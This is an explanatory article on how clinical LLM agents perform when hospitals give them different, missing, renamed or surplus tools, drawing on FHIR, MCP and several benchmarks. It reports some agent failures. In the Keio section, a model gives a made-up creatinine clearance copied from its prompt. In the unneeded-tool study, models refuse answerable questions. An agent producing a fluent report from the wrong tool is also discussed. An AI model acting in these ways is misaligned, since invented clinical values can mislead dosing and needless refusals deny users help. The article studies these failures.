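# How LLM agents cope when their tools differ between hospitals

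## What is an agent's tool set, and how can it vary?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a patient's record, measure a tumour on a scan or order a blood test. An LLM agent can do such tasks by calling tools, which are functions such as a record search, a risk calculator or an image model that marks abnormalities on an X-ray. The model chooses a tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next, then repeats the process. Every hospital in a country can run the same language model, but each has its own tools. When an agent moves to a new site (a hospital or other institution that deploys it), one of its usual tools may be missing, another may appear three times and a third may have a new name.

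### The agent loop

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in electronic health records. A program of about 300 lines of Python sits between the model and the record system. At each step it sends the model a standing instruction, the task, the history of the run and the definitions of 14 tools. If the reply contains tool calls, the program carries them out, adds the results to the history and sends everything again. If the reply contains no call, the program treats the text as the final answer. The run also ends after 100 steps, or sooner if the agent gets stuck, for instance when one tool returns the same error five times in a row.

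Nine of the 14 tools search the record. Four add to it by creating a medication order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment or a message. The last one writes a file. In one run the agent had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency. It began with broad searches for her diagnoses, active drugs, laboratory results and vital signs, then searched for single values such as cortisol. Liu and colleagues treat the full record as a hidden state that each call reveals only in part. The tool set therefore limits what the agent can find out as well as what it can do. For example, this agent could not read clinical notes without the tool that searches them.

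### What the model receives about a tool

The model receives a short definition of each tool, not its code, and has to determine from that definition whether the tool suits the job. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used specification, lists the usual contents: a name, a plain-language description, an input schema (which values the tool needs and in what format) and, optionally, an output schema.

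*How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a radiology benchmark in which one tool, TOOL17, is defined as a report generator suitable only for X-rays of the head and neck. The tool requires an image and accepts optional inputs such as the patient's details, a diagnosis and outlines of any abnormality. Its definition also gives a performance score between 0.4 and 0.88, which rises as the agent supplies more of the optional inputs.

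This tool's name doesn't indicate what it does, so the model has to rely on the free-text description, which is the only place the restriction to head and neck X-rays appears. A program that checks only the format of the call would accept a chest CT, because that is also an image. The Model Context Protocol also has no dedicated field for a tool's accuracy, so unless the developer includes a figure in the description, the model has little information for choosing between two tools that look alike.

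### FHIR and MCP

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), developed by the standards organisation HL7, is the standard data format and web interface that many health record systems use to exchange records. FHIR divides a record into typed resources, such as Patient, Observation (which covers data such as laboratory results and vital signs) and MedicationRequest. Each resource is a small structured document with its own identifier, and resources can refer to one another. An Observation, for example, refers to the Patient it describes. Software reads and creates resources through ordinary web requests, and 13 of the 14 tools in the agent above are wrappers around such requests.

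FHIR standardizes the form of the exchange but leaves much of the content to the hospital. Sites can adapt the base resources to local requirements, "which happens a lot", according to HL7, because healthcare varies widely and has no central authority that could impose common practices. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents may therefore find the same clinical fact recorded in different resource types, fields or codes at two sites, and optional fields filled in at one site but not the other. These differences can even occur within a single chart. In the paper's sample record, one of three medication requests contains the drug's details instead of pointing to a separate Medication resource, so a tool that only followed pointers would miss that drug.

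Developers can inspect some of this variation before connecting an agent. A FHIR server can publish what HL7 calls a capability statement, which describes what the system can do. Oracle's *Gets capabilities and configurations of implementation* gives the web address where its record system returns this statement for a particular deployment. The statement does not cover staff habits, such as which optional fields people fill in.

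The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects tools of any kind to language models. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, and its use has spread far beyond medicine. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The agent's program requests a list of tools from a server and later calls one by name, which may be a FHIR search or an image model. MCP is convenient but not required, and Liu and colleagues give their tool definitions to the model directly.

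An agent's tool list can vary even within one hospital. Under the Model Context Protocol, the list may change over time and may depend on the authorisation sent with the request. A radiologist's login and a ward nurse's login can therefore give the agent different tools.

### Tool configurations and their differences

A tool configuration is the exact set of tools, with their descriptions and permissions, that an agent has at one site. The importance of most differences between configurations depends on the task. A surplus tool is available but not needed for the current task, so the agent should leave it alone. For example, a treatment planner is surplus when a doctor asks for an X-ray report but essential when the doctor asks for a treatment plan. Overlapping tools can do the same step, perhaps with different quality, so the agent has to choose between them to complete the step.

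A missing capability is something the task needs that no available tool can do. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three forms, in rising order of how hard they are to spot:

- A whole category is missing. The site has no report generator of any kind, and a glance at the list is enough to see it.
- The category exists for the wrong body region or image type. The site has a report generator, but it handles CT and the case is an X-ray. The agent has to compare the description with the case.
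- A required function is missing. A detector covers chest X-rays, but the findings it can report do not include a collapsed lung, and a collapsed lung is what the doctor asked about. Here the agent has to compare the small print of the description with the question.

Hospitals can also name or arrange the same capabilities differently. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but may repeat across servers. If two servers each offer a tool called "search", the connecting program should tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The same function may then reach the model as "search" at one hospital and "radiology.search" at another. Knorr and colleagues argue from earlier work that a tool's name, inputs and description strongly affect how reliably an agent uses it.

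Rearranging a tool set changes it more than renaming its tools does, as the two record agents already mentioned show. Liu and colleagues' agent has nine search tools, including separate ones for laboratory results, vital signs and social history, although FHIR stores all of these as Observations. Knorr and colleagues' agent has one retrieval tool, which takes a patient and a resource type, and a second tool that runs Python code. Either agent can find a cortisol value. The first searches laboratory results for one test code, while the second fetches all the patient's Observations and writes a few lines of code to pick out the right one. A plan written for one tool set will therefore not run on the other, even though neither agent lacks a capability.

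### Solvable and unsolvable tasks

A task is solvable at a site if at least one sequence of the available tools can complete it. Each tool in the sequence must cover the case at hand, each required input must come from the original request or an earlier tool, and the last tool must deliver what the user asked for. If no such sequence exists, the task is unsolvable at that site, even if a radiologist there could do it.

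A fallback path is a sequence of tools that works when the usual sequence fails. For example, a hospital may have no tool that diagnoses directly from an image, but still have one that diagnoses from the image together with outlines of the organs and abnormalities. If it also has tools that draw those outlines, the agent can run them first and then use the results to reach a diagnosis.

"Complete" needs a careful definition, as TOOL17 shows. This report generator can run on an image alone, but it then performs at the low end of its range. At a site with such a generator and no anomaly detector, the report task is solvable if any report will do, but not if the report must be based on detected abnormalities and a diagnosis. The tool list doesn't determine which standard applies, so whoever sets the task has to decide beforehand.

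### Absent tools and faulty tools

A tool fault occurs when a tool is available but returns an error, a stale result or a wrong one. Unlike a missing tool, a faulty tool may work if the agent tries again or corrects the inputs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses different error messages for missing tools and failed ones. If an agent calls a tool name that the server doesn't know, the server returns a protocol error, "Unknown tool". If the tool exists but fails, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, such as that a date was in the wrong format. The program connecting to the server should pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the call. Passing on an "Unknown tool" message is optional, so an agent may get less information when a tool is missing than when it fails.

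An agent's tool list can also be out of date. Since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, servers attach a lifetime to their tool lists so that programs can reuse a copy instead of requesting the list at every turn. If a hospital withdraws a tool during that period, the copy may still include it, and the agent may try to call a tool that is no longer available.

Faults are harder to handle when they produce no error message. Knorr and colleagues point out that a single malformed search term can return an empty result with no warning. In the adrenal case above, a search for one hormone test (ACTH) returned no entries. The result would look the same whether the patient never had the test, the hospital files it under another code, or the search itself contained a mistake.

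### One X-ray report at three hospitals

For example, a doctor might give an agent a chest X-ray and ask for a report. Zheng and colleagues divide this job into five steps: identify the body region (anatomy classification), identify the type of image (modality classification), find abnormalities, make a diagnosis and generate the report. The three hospitals in this example are invented.

Hospital A has exactly one suitable tool for each step. The two classifiers take only the image and return "chest" and "X-ray". The anomaly detector and the diagnosis tool each take the image and those two labels. The report generator combines the outputs of the other four tools. The agent should run all five and deliver the report. Four orders are correct, because the two classifiers can swap places and so can the detector and the diagnosis tool.

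At Hospital B the first four tools are the same, but the report generator handles only CT. The site has no other way to produce a report from an X-ray, so the task is unsolvable. The agent should say so and specify that the missing tool is a report generator for chest X-rays. It can still give the doctor the abnormalities and the diagnosis, provided it does not present them as the finished report. The agent could detect the problem before its first call if the doctor wrote "chest X-ray" in the request, but if the request said only "this image", it has to run the two classifiers first. An easy mistake is to send the X-ray to the CT generator anyway, which may well return a fluent report.

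Hospital C has every tool the task needs. Three anomaly detectors accept chest X-rays, and their descriptions give performance scores of, say, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The list also contains dozens of unneeded tools for limb ultrasound, breast MRI, spine CT and treatment planning. The agent should ignore these, pick the detector with the score of 0.85 and otherwise proceed as at Hospital A.

| Site | Tools for the report | Is the task solvable? | Correct behaviour |
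|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | One suitable tool for each of the five steps | Yes | Complete the report |
| Hospital B | As at A, but the report generator handles only CT | No | Say that no tool can generate a chest X-ray report; do not use the CT generator |
| Hospital C | As at A, plus two weaker anomaly detectors and many surplus tools | Yes | Choose the best detector, ignore the surplus tools, complete the report |

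Suppose an examiner writes an answer key at Hospital A, with one point for each of the five steps in the list, and uses it at every hospital. At Hospital B, an agent that feeds the X-ray to the CT generator gets all five points, while an agent that stops and explains the gap loses one. At Hospital C, an agent gets the same marks whether it picks the best detector or the worst. Listing tools by name instead of by step would not fix the key, because a renamed tool would then count as an error. Rewarding caution everywhere would not fix it either, because "no available tool can write this report" is the right answer at B but the wrong one at A and C. The examiner has to work out the correct answer for each pairing of a task with a tool configuration, starting with whether the task can be solved with those tools at all.

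## Why do hospitals give the same agent different tools?

Hospitals A, B and C are fictional, but tools also differ between real hospitals. Each hospital buys a record system, turns on some of its functions, adds software from other companies and decides which staff may use it. Any of these decisions can add a tool to an agent's list, remove one or change what a tool returns.

### The record system

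Many of an agent's tools access the hospital's record system, so they depend on its vendor. Vendors now supply agents too. Epic, a market leader in the United States, offers Art for clinicians, Penny for billing and operations, and Emmie for patients, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. Pennic's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (2026) describes a rival agent that offers nurses voice search, summaries and bedside charting.

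Two hospitals with the same vendor can still give an agent different tools. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that Epic's agents, and agents that hospitals build on its platform, can now fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications. If only one of two Epic hospitals has connected its scan-booking application, the same agent will have a booking tool only at that hospital.

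Record systems can vary even within one organisation. Northwell Health in New York is moving more than 30 core record systems, across 28 hospitals and hundreds of outpatient sites, to Epic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Until the move is finished, an agent serving the whole group might need one laboratory search tool for Epic and others, with different names and inputs, for the old systems.

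### FHIR resources and write actions

Two hospitals can both support FHIR and still offer an agent different data. Since the start of 2023, US rules have required certified record systems to provide a FHIR interface, but only for a standard set of data. SMART Health IT (2026), the Boston Children's Hospital team that developed the standard for connecting apps to records through FHIR, told the US government that a "long tail" of other information does not map cleanly onto FHIR resources. An agent may have no tool for finding that information unless the hospital builds one.

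Performance also varies. SMART Health IT cites a 2023 test of bulk export, which downloads the records of a whole group of patients, at five sites. Exporting about 1,000 patients' records took 26 to 35 hours at three of the sites, and only some sites could filter the export by date. An agent that looks up one patient would not normally use bulk export, but the test shows how differently sites can implement the same standard.

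Write actions depend on scopes, the permissions a record system grants to an application. Scopes determine which resource types the application can reach and whether it can change them. As SMART Health IT points out, an application with read-only scopes cannot place an order through that connection, regardless of the model's output. The record agent described earlier has four tools that create orders, appointments and messages. If its access were read-only, a developer could remove those tools from the list, and the agent would find them missing. If the developer left them in, they would look normal to the agent but fail on every call.

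### Imaging models and calculators

Hospitals get their predictive models from different places. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in a 2024 survey, 80% of hospitals used models from their record vendor and 50% used models they had developed themselves. An agent that relies on a readmission score developed by one hospital will probably not have that tool at another.

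Tools with similar labels can also do different jobs. According to TechTarget, Epic's chest X-ray findings tool reads the written report, records an incidental finding and schedules the follow-up. It can't replace a model that looks for abnormalities in the image itself, but an agent might confuse the two if their descriptions were vague.

Calculators are easier to copy because their formulas are public, but they still need patient data. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how well the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood, needs the patient's age, sex, weight and blood creatinine. If a hospital has the calculator but no tool that returns weight, the agent can see the calculator but cannot use it.

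Price may also become a reason that tools differ. SMART Health IT warned in February 2026 that vendors could demand separate contracts or fees for the interfaces that agents use. A hospital that declined to pay would then have fewer tools, even if its record system supported more.

### Local permissions

An agent's tools can depend on who is logged in. *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes giving each patient, physician or staff role its own agent with a fixed set of approved tools. The operating system blocks everything else, so the restriction does not depend on the model following instructions. A physician's agent could write medication orders and assessment notes, while a patient's agent could write only to documents such as symptom logs.

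Yang and colleagues tested only the memory component of this proposal. Still, it illustrates how two hospitals with identical software could produce different tool lists by defining the boundaries between roles differently.

### Custom tools

Hospitals increasingly build their own agents and tools. Epic's Agent Factory lets an organisation add its own policies and knowledge bases to an agent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026) describes an agent at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey that helps neonatal intensive care nurses look up best practices and internal policies. If another hospital copied that policy search, the agent would see the same name and description but get different rules back.

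So far, most agents in use at hospitals do administrative work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* describes one at Intermountain Health that sorted over 150,000 IT incidents in five months. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but has not extended them beyond those departments. Mass General Brigham has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Hospitals therefore have little experience of moving a clinical agent from one site to another.

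### How widely hospitals differ

The most detailed official figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey on information technology. Strawley and Barker (2026) used it in *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* to study application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. APIs can follow a common standard such as FHIR (standards-based) or the vendor's own rules (proprietary). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) gives 2024 figures for predictive AI.

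| Hospitals | Send record data to outside software for a clinical purpose | Do so through a standards-based API | Use predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 39% | 71% |
| Part of a hospital system | 90% | 47% | 86% |
| Independent | 67% | 21% | 37% |
| More than 100 beds | 90% | 44% | – |
| 100 beds or fewer | 76% | 34% | – |
| Urban | – | – | 81% |
| Rural | – | – | 56% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | – | – | 50% |

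The record vendor matters even more than size. Among hospitals with one of the three most common record systems, 43% sent clinical data to outside software through a standards-based API, compared with 15% of the rest. Hospitals that sent data used proprietary or older connections more often than standards-based ones, and a developer may have to rebuild those connections for each site. The Federation of American Hospitals (2025) adds that access is harder for clinicians' apps than for patients' apps, and that some providers resort to apps that require manual data entry.

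Only 51% of the acute care hospitals surveyed responded, although Strawley and Barker weighted the answers to compensate. The survey also counted data connections and AI models, not the tools that an agent can call, so it only indirectly suggests that an agent at a small independent hospital would have fewer tools than one at a large hospital system.

Adoption has probably grown since then. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record system and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review, *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*). In a market research survey of 120 health systems, 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026). The American Hospital Association (2026) has included questions on AI and APIs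 in its new survey.

### EHR-MCP at Keio University Hospital

In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) built tools for a real hospital and measured how well an agent used them. They connected the language model GPT-4.1 to a copy, updated every 24 hours, of the records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. Four of the agent's five custom tools retrieved basic patient information, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotic treatment, and the fifth was a Cockcroft–Gault calculator.

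The six tasks came from the infection control team's work. The researchers chose eight past patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Physicians extracted the correct answers by hand, and the researchers ran each prompt 10 times.

| Task | Tools needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest body weight | Basic information | Correct for every patient |
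| White blood cell count nearest to a date | Laboratory results | Wrong for one patient in 5 of 10 runs |
| Dates and bacteria of blood cultures | Bacterial cultures | Bacteria all correct; one patient's list included samples other than blood |
| Antibiotics on a given day | Antibiotic treatment | Correct for every patient |
| Creatinine clearance | Basic information, laboratory results, calculator | Correct for all but one patient |
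| Days of vancomycin after blood cultures turned negative | Bacterial cultures, antibiotic treatment | Wrong for some patients in all 10 runs |

The model always chose the right tools, and its mistakes were in the inputs it gave them and in how it read the results. In one run, it had to find the white blood cell count nearest to 22 April 2024 and requested every laboratory result since 1 January. The tool returned an error because the request matched 2,513 records and the limit was 1,000. The error message included a suggestion to use a shorter period, but the model reported the failure instead of trying again.

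A more dangerous error occurred in the creatinine task. The model first searched a single day's results, which did not include blood creatinine. In a successful run, it then searched the previous day, found the value and calculated a clearance of 113.6 mL/min. In a failed run with the same patient, it stopped after the first search and answered 21.5, a number copied from the example answer in its prompt. Doctors use creatinine clearance to set drug doses, and 21.5 would wrongly suggest severely impaired kidneys.

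Permissions also affected this task. According to its description, the basic information tool returned sex and date of birth, but access restrictions blocked automated retrieval of sex and age. In the published logs, the personal information field came back empty. The researchers looked up both values themselves and wrote them into the prompt. Unless a hospital allowed the agent to access these fields, a person or another tool would have to supply them.

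Another hospital would have to rebuild much of this system. Each of the four retrieval tools puts its inputs into a fixed database query written for Keio's data warehouse, which copies a Fujitsu record system. A hospital with a different database would need new queries and would have to adapt the predefined list of antibiotics, the Japanese test names and the units. The calculator could probably move unchanged because it only does arithmetic on four inputs. Masayoshi and colleagues expect that developers could handle local differences inside the tools without changing the rest of the system, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

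Keio's results show only that GPT-4.1 handled simple lookups well with five distinct tools built for the hospital's own records. Eight patients are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and the agent never had to choose between overlapping tools.

### Why a score from one hospital may not transfer

A simpler version of this problem arose with a model from Epic that many US hospitals used to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When comparing a hospital stay with sepsis to one without, the model gave the stay with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold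 studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

At every hospital, that model took in a patient's data and returned a risk score. The patients and data could differ between sites, but researchers could measure its performance the same way everywhere. With an agent, the available actions also change, and the correct behaviour can change with them, as it did between Hospitals A and B.

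Differences in permissions can change an agent's score a lot, even if the model and the patients stay the same. Suppose an agent completes 46 of 100 tasks at a hospital where it can place orders, and 30 of those 46 require an order. At a hospital that grants read-only access, it can complete at most 16 of those 46. The drop would reflect the hospital's permissions rather than a loss of clinical skill.

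The form of the data could also matter. In an October 2026 letter to the US Food and Drug Administration, SMART Health IT said that software tested on FHIR data may perform differently on a vendor's proprietary extract, and vice versa. The argument is plausible, but SMART Health IT developed the FHIR-based standard that it recommends, and the letter cites no experiment comparing the two kinds of data.

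### Benchmarks with fixed tools

Clinical agent benchmarks usually hold the tools constant so that any difference in scores comes from the models. For PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues gave all 12 models the same 14 tools and the same type of FHIR server, loaded with adapted patient records from Stanford. The 100 tasks required an average of 27 tool calls each. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt and succeeded on all three attempts for 28%. This is a sound way to compare models, but it doesn't measure how the 46% would change if a hospital removed the clinical notes search or added a second one.

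Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, tested 18 models on 107 tasks with medical images and reports, using five fixed tools. They state that their benchmark does not cover the full diversity of institutions, regions or tools. Their results show that a model's score depends strongly on whether it has tools and who chooses them. GPT-5.4 scored 31.5 out of 100 when it chose its own tools, 49.5 when the researchers supplied the correct next tool at each step, and 60.7 without any tools. Poor tool choice is only part of the explanation, because 64% of all runs in which models chose their own tools also contained technical errors in the exchange between model and tools.

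*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and concluded that research still consists mostly of benchmarks and controlled evaluations. Masayoshi and colleagues worked at one hospital, and neither PhysicianBench nor MedCTA compares hospitals, so none of these three studies can show how much an agent's results would change between hospitals with different tools. The closest substitute for such a comparison is an experiment that deliberately changes the tool list.

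## Do tools the task does not need lower performance?

Most tasks need only a few of the tools on an agent's list. For example, the record agent in PhysicianBench needs only one of its 14 tools to find one cortisol value. In published experiments, unneeded tools lowered some models' scores by more than 20 percentage points and made no clear difference to others. In one experiment, large models did better with the longer list.

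Surplus tools can do harm in four ways:

- The agent confuses tools with similar descriptions.
- The extra definitions lengthen the context, the text that the model has to process at every step.
- A slightly higher risk of error at each step compounds over a long plan.
- The model treats its tools as a limit on what it may answer, and declines questions that it could answer without any tool.

Most of the evidence on these four mechanisms comes from outside medicine, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a hospital.

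### Similar descriptions

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four language models 102 simulated office tasks, such as moving an appointment or drafting a reply to an email. The full list held 100 tools, many of them designed to mislead. Some closely resembled the right tool ("search_emails" and "search_email_ids"), some were useful only at a later step, and others belonged to unrelated work such as payments.

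With all 100 tools visible, the models completed 83% of the tasks and chose a wrong tool 1.25 times per task on average. Two filters that shortened the list made the results worse. With a keyword filter that kept only the five tools sharing the most words with the task, the models completed 61% of the tasks and made 2.36 wrong choices per task. With a filter that kept only the tools whose required inputs were already known, about six at each step, they completed 65% and made 1.98 wrong choices per task.

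The keyword filter could have failed because it favours tools that look alike or because it can drop the tool the agent needs. Babu and Iyer do not report how often each happened. The filter based on known inputs gives clearer evidence, because the inputs for the correct next tool are always known, so that tool should have stayed on the list. Most failures with this filter probably came from the agent choosing wrongly among half a dozen plausible tools. For these models, a few plausible alternatives seem to have hurt performance more than a long list did.

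Hospital tool lists can easily contain such alternatives. For example, searches for laboratory orders and laboratory results both match a request for "the latest cortisol test", but only the results search returns the value.

### Longer context

Sending every tool definition at every step uses many tokens (the word fragments that models process). In Babu and Iyer's tests, a task used about 24,600 tokens with 100 tools visible and about 2,400 with one tool visible at a time. The extra tokens cost money even if the agent gets the right answer.

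It is harder to tell whether the length of the tool list itself lowers accuracy, because a longer list usually also makes it harder to choose the right tool. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *The 99% Success Paradox* that a model's accuracy could drop substantially when it received 100 retrieved documents instead of 10. However, they used only 50 questions per setting, and the extra material was ordinary text, not tool definitions.

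*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,063 questions about data tables. Models must answer them using a set of 100 simple tools, such as one that filters rows and one that calculates a mean, and may not write code or see the full tables. K and colleagues propose this arrangement for sensitive data such as patient records. They compared the full set of tools with a reduced set that held only the tools used in one known solution to each question.

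| Model | Easy questions, needed tools only | Easy questions, all 100 tools | Hard questions, needed tools only | Hard questions, all 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6% | 93.7% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
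| xLAM-1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Jamba-3B | 24.3% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Hermes-7B | 43.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |

The small models did much worse with the full set of tools. The large models mostly did better with it, which is the main evidence against the idea that surplus tools always do harm. K and colleagues suggest that large models can handle the longer context and benefit from the flexibility. A question may have several solutions, and a model that starts on one other than the known solution will soon need a tool that the reduced set lacks.

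The reduced sets may also have been too small. The known solutions came from runs where a model had seen the correct Python code and five sample rows of the table. With those hints, a model might not need the tool that lists a table's columns, so the reduced set would leave it out. The experiment therefore shows that cutting a list down to one solution's tools can hurt a capable model, but not that 90 irrelevant tools would help one.

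InData also cannot separate the effect of a longer context from that of a harder choice between tools, because both changed together. A cleaner test would replace the surplus tool definitions with the same amount of unrelated text.

### Errors that compound over a plan

If an agent chooses correctly with probability *p* at each step, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, it completes an eight-step task 85% of the time. If surplus tools lower the per-step rate to 95%, that falls to 66%. An average PhysicianBench task takes 27 calls, and at that length the agent would finish 58% of the time at the higher rate and 25% at the lower.

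This calculation is pessimistic because agents can recover from some mistakes. Babu and Iyer's models completed most tasks despite making more than one wrong choice per task. Recovery depends on the agent seeing the result of each call, so unneeded tools should lower performance more when an agent writes its whole plan in advance.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested both ways of planning. Their benchmark contains 4,209 cases from 22 subject areas, in five groups:

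- 1,109 cases ask for a complete plan before the agent acts.
- 900 cases supply a partly finished run and ask for the next one to three actions.
- 1,500 cases add surplus tools.
- 300 cases include a tool that fails.
- 400 cases are impossible to solve.

The cases come from existing benchmarks and from real use of an online agent platform. Sun and colleagues used a language model to make many of them longer, then checked them with software and by hand. Another language model grades the plans on whether they are logical, workable and complete. No program carries out the plans, so one that scores well could still fail in practice.

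To test the effect of surplus tools, Sun and colleagues took 150 complete-plan cases and 150 next-action cases. They made five versions of each case, adding 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 tools that were related to the task but did not help with it. They then compared each model's accuracy with and without the added tools.

| Model | Complete plan, original tools | Complete plan, tools added | Next actions, original tools | Next actions, tools added |
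|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 30.7% | 29.7% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 22.3% | 23.4% | 77.3% | 74.0% |

Across the 12 models tested, the added tools lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points for complete plans and 0.8 points for next actions. Individual changes of a few points may be due to chance, because each of the 150 original cases accounts for 0.7 points.

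Some models' scores barely fell because they were already low. The five models that wrote correct plans more than half the time lost between 6.6 and 22.0 points. The other seven started below 33%, and their changes ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.2. An added tool can't make a plan fail if the plan is already wrong. Qwen3VL-32B, for example, used added tools in its complete plans almost as often as GPT-5 did (108 times against 115), but lost only 1.5 points.

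A small drop in next-action scores can become a large drop in completed tasks. In next-action tests, the model receives a correct history and makes only the next one or few decisions, so it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. If GPT-5's two scores were its chances of getting each single step right, it would complete an eight-step task 28% of the time with the original tools and 15% with the added ones. A real agent might do better by correcting itself.

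Sun and colleagues also found that every model became less accurate when it had to predict three actions instead of one. This supports the explanation that errors compound across steps, although accuracy would also fall without surplus tools. None of this evidence shows how large the effect would be in hospitals, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may under-represent specialised fields such as biomedicine.

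### Tools as a limit on answers

An unneeded tool can lower an agent's performance even if the agent never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas, each with one tool. Only one question in each pair needed the tool. For example, a weather tool could look up the current weather in Paris, but it could not help answer which atmospheric layer contains most weather.

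Six models answered the questions that needed no tool, first without a tool and then with the related tool available. The instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged using it. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% overall.

| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with one unneeded tool | Trials in which it called the unneeded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
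| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Unnecessary calls may explain many of Llama's failures but cannot explain Flash-Lite's. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it responded that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would have scored well on a test that checked only whether a model avoided calling the unneeded tool.

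The drop was largest in subjects where the tool's function was close to the question. With a tool that calculated definite integrals, half of the models correctly answered fewer than about 37% of the questions on indefinite integrals. This fits the idea that the models assume they should only answer questions the tool can handle. Grok and GPT-OSS did not make this mistake.

A successful tool call earlier in the conversation did not reliably help. Of the 1,056 answers that changed from correct to wrong when the tool was added, 410 were correct again after such a call, but another 232 that had stayed correct became wrong.

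The study has several weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers and was also one of the six models tested. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and some subjects contained repeated questions. Paturi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so GPT-OSS's fall of 1.2 points could be due to chance. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a fall of 76 points on questions with a single checkable answer. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one tool at a time, so a newer model with a hospital's full list of tools could behave differently.

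Using the tool-calling format can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave GPT-4.1-mini school maths problems, most of them with distracting text added. It solved 90.7% by reasoning alone and 76.6% with a calculator. The gap was slightly wider on the original problems, so the distracting text did not cause it.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculator with a dummy that returned nothing useful. Accuracy fell to 48.8%, from 86.8% when the model used the tool-calling style without a tool. Real calculator results recovered only 27.8 of the 38 points lost. On questions that required searching through documents, the same model lost less than one point by using tools. A calculator may therefore do more harm than good on arithmetic the model can already do, while a record search gives it facts it cannot get any other way.

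### An instruction about scope

Paturi and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They instructed the models that tools are optional, that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge", and that a model should answer directly if no tool suits the question. They call this a one-sentence instruction, but the printed version has four sentences.

| Model | Correct when the tool was not needed, before → after | Correct when the tool was needed, before → after |
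|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
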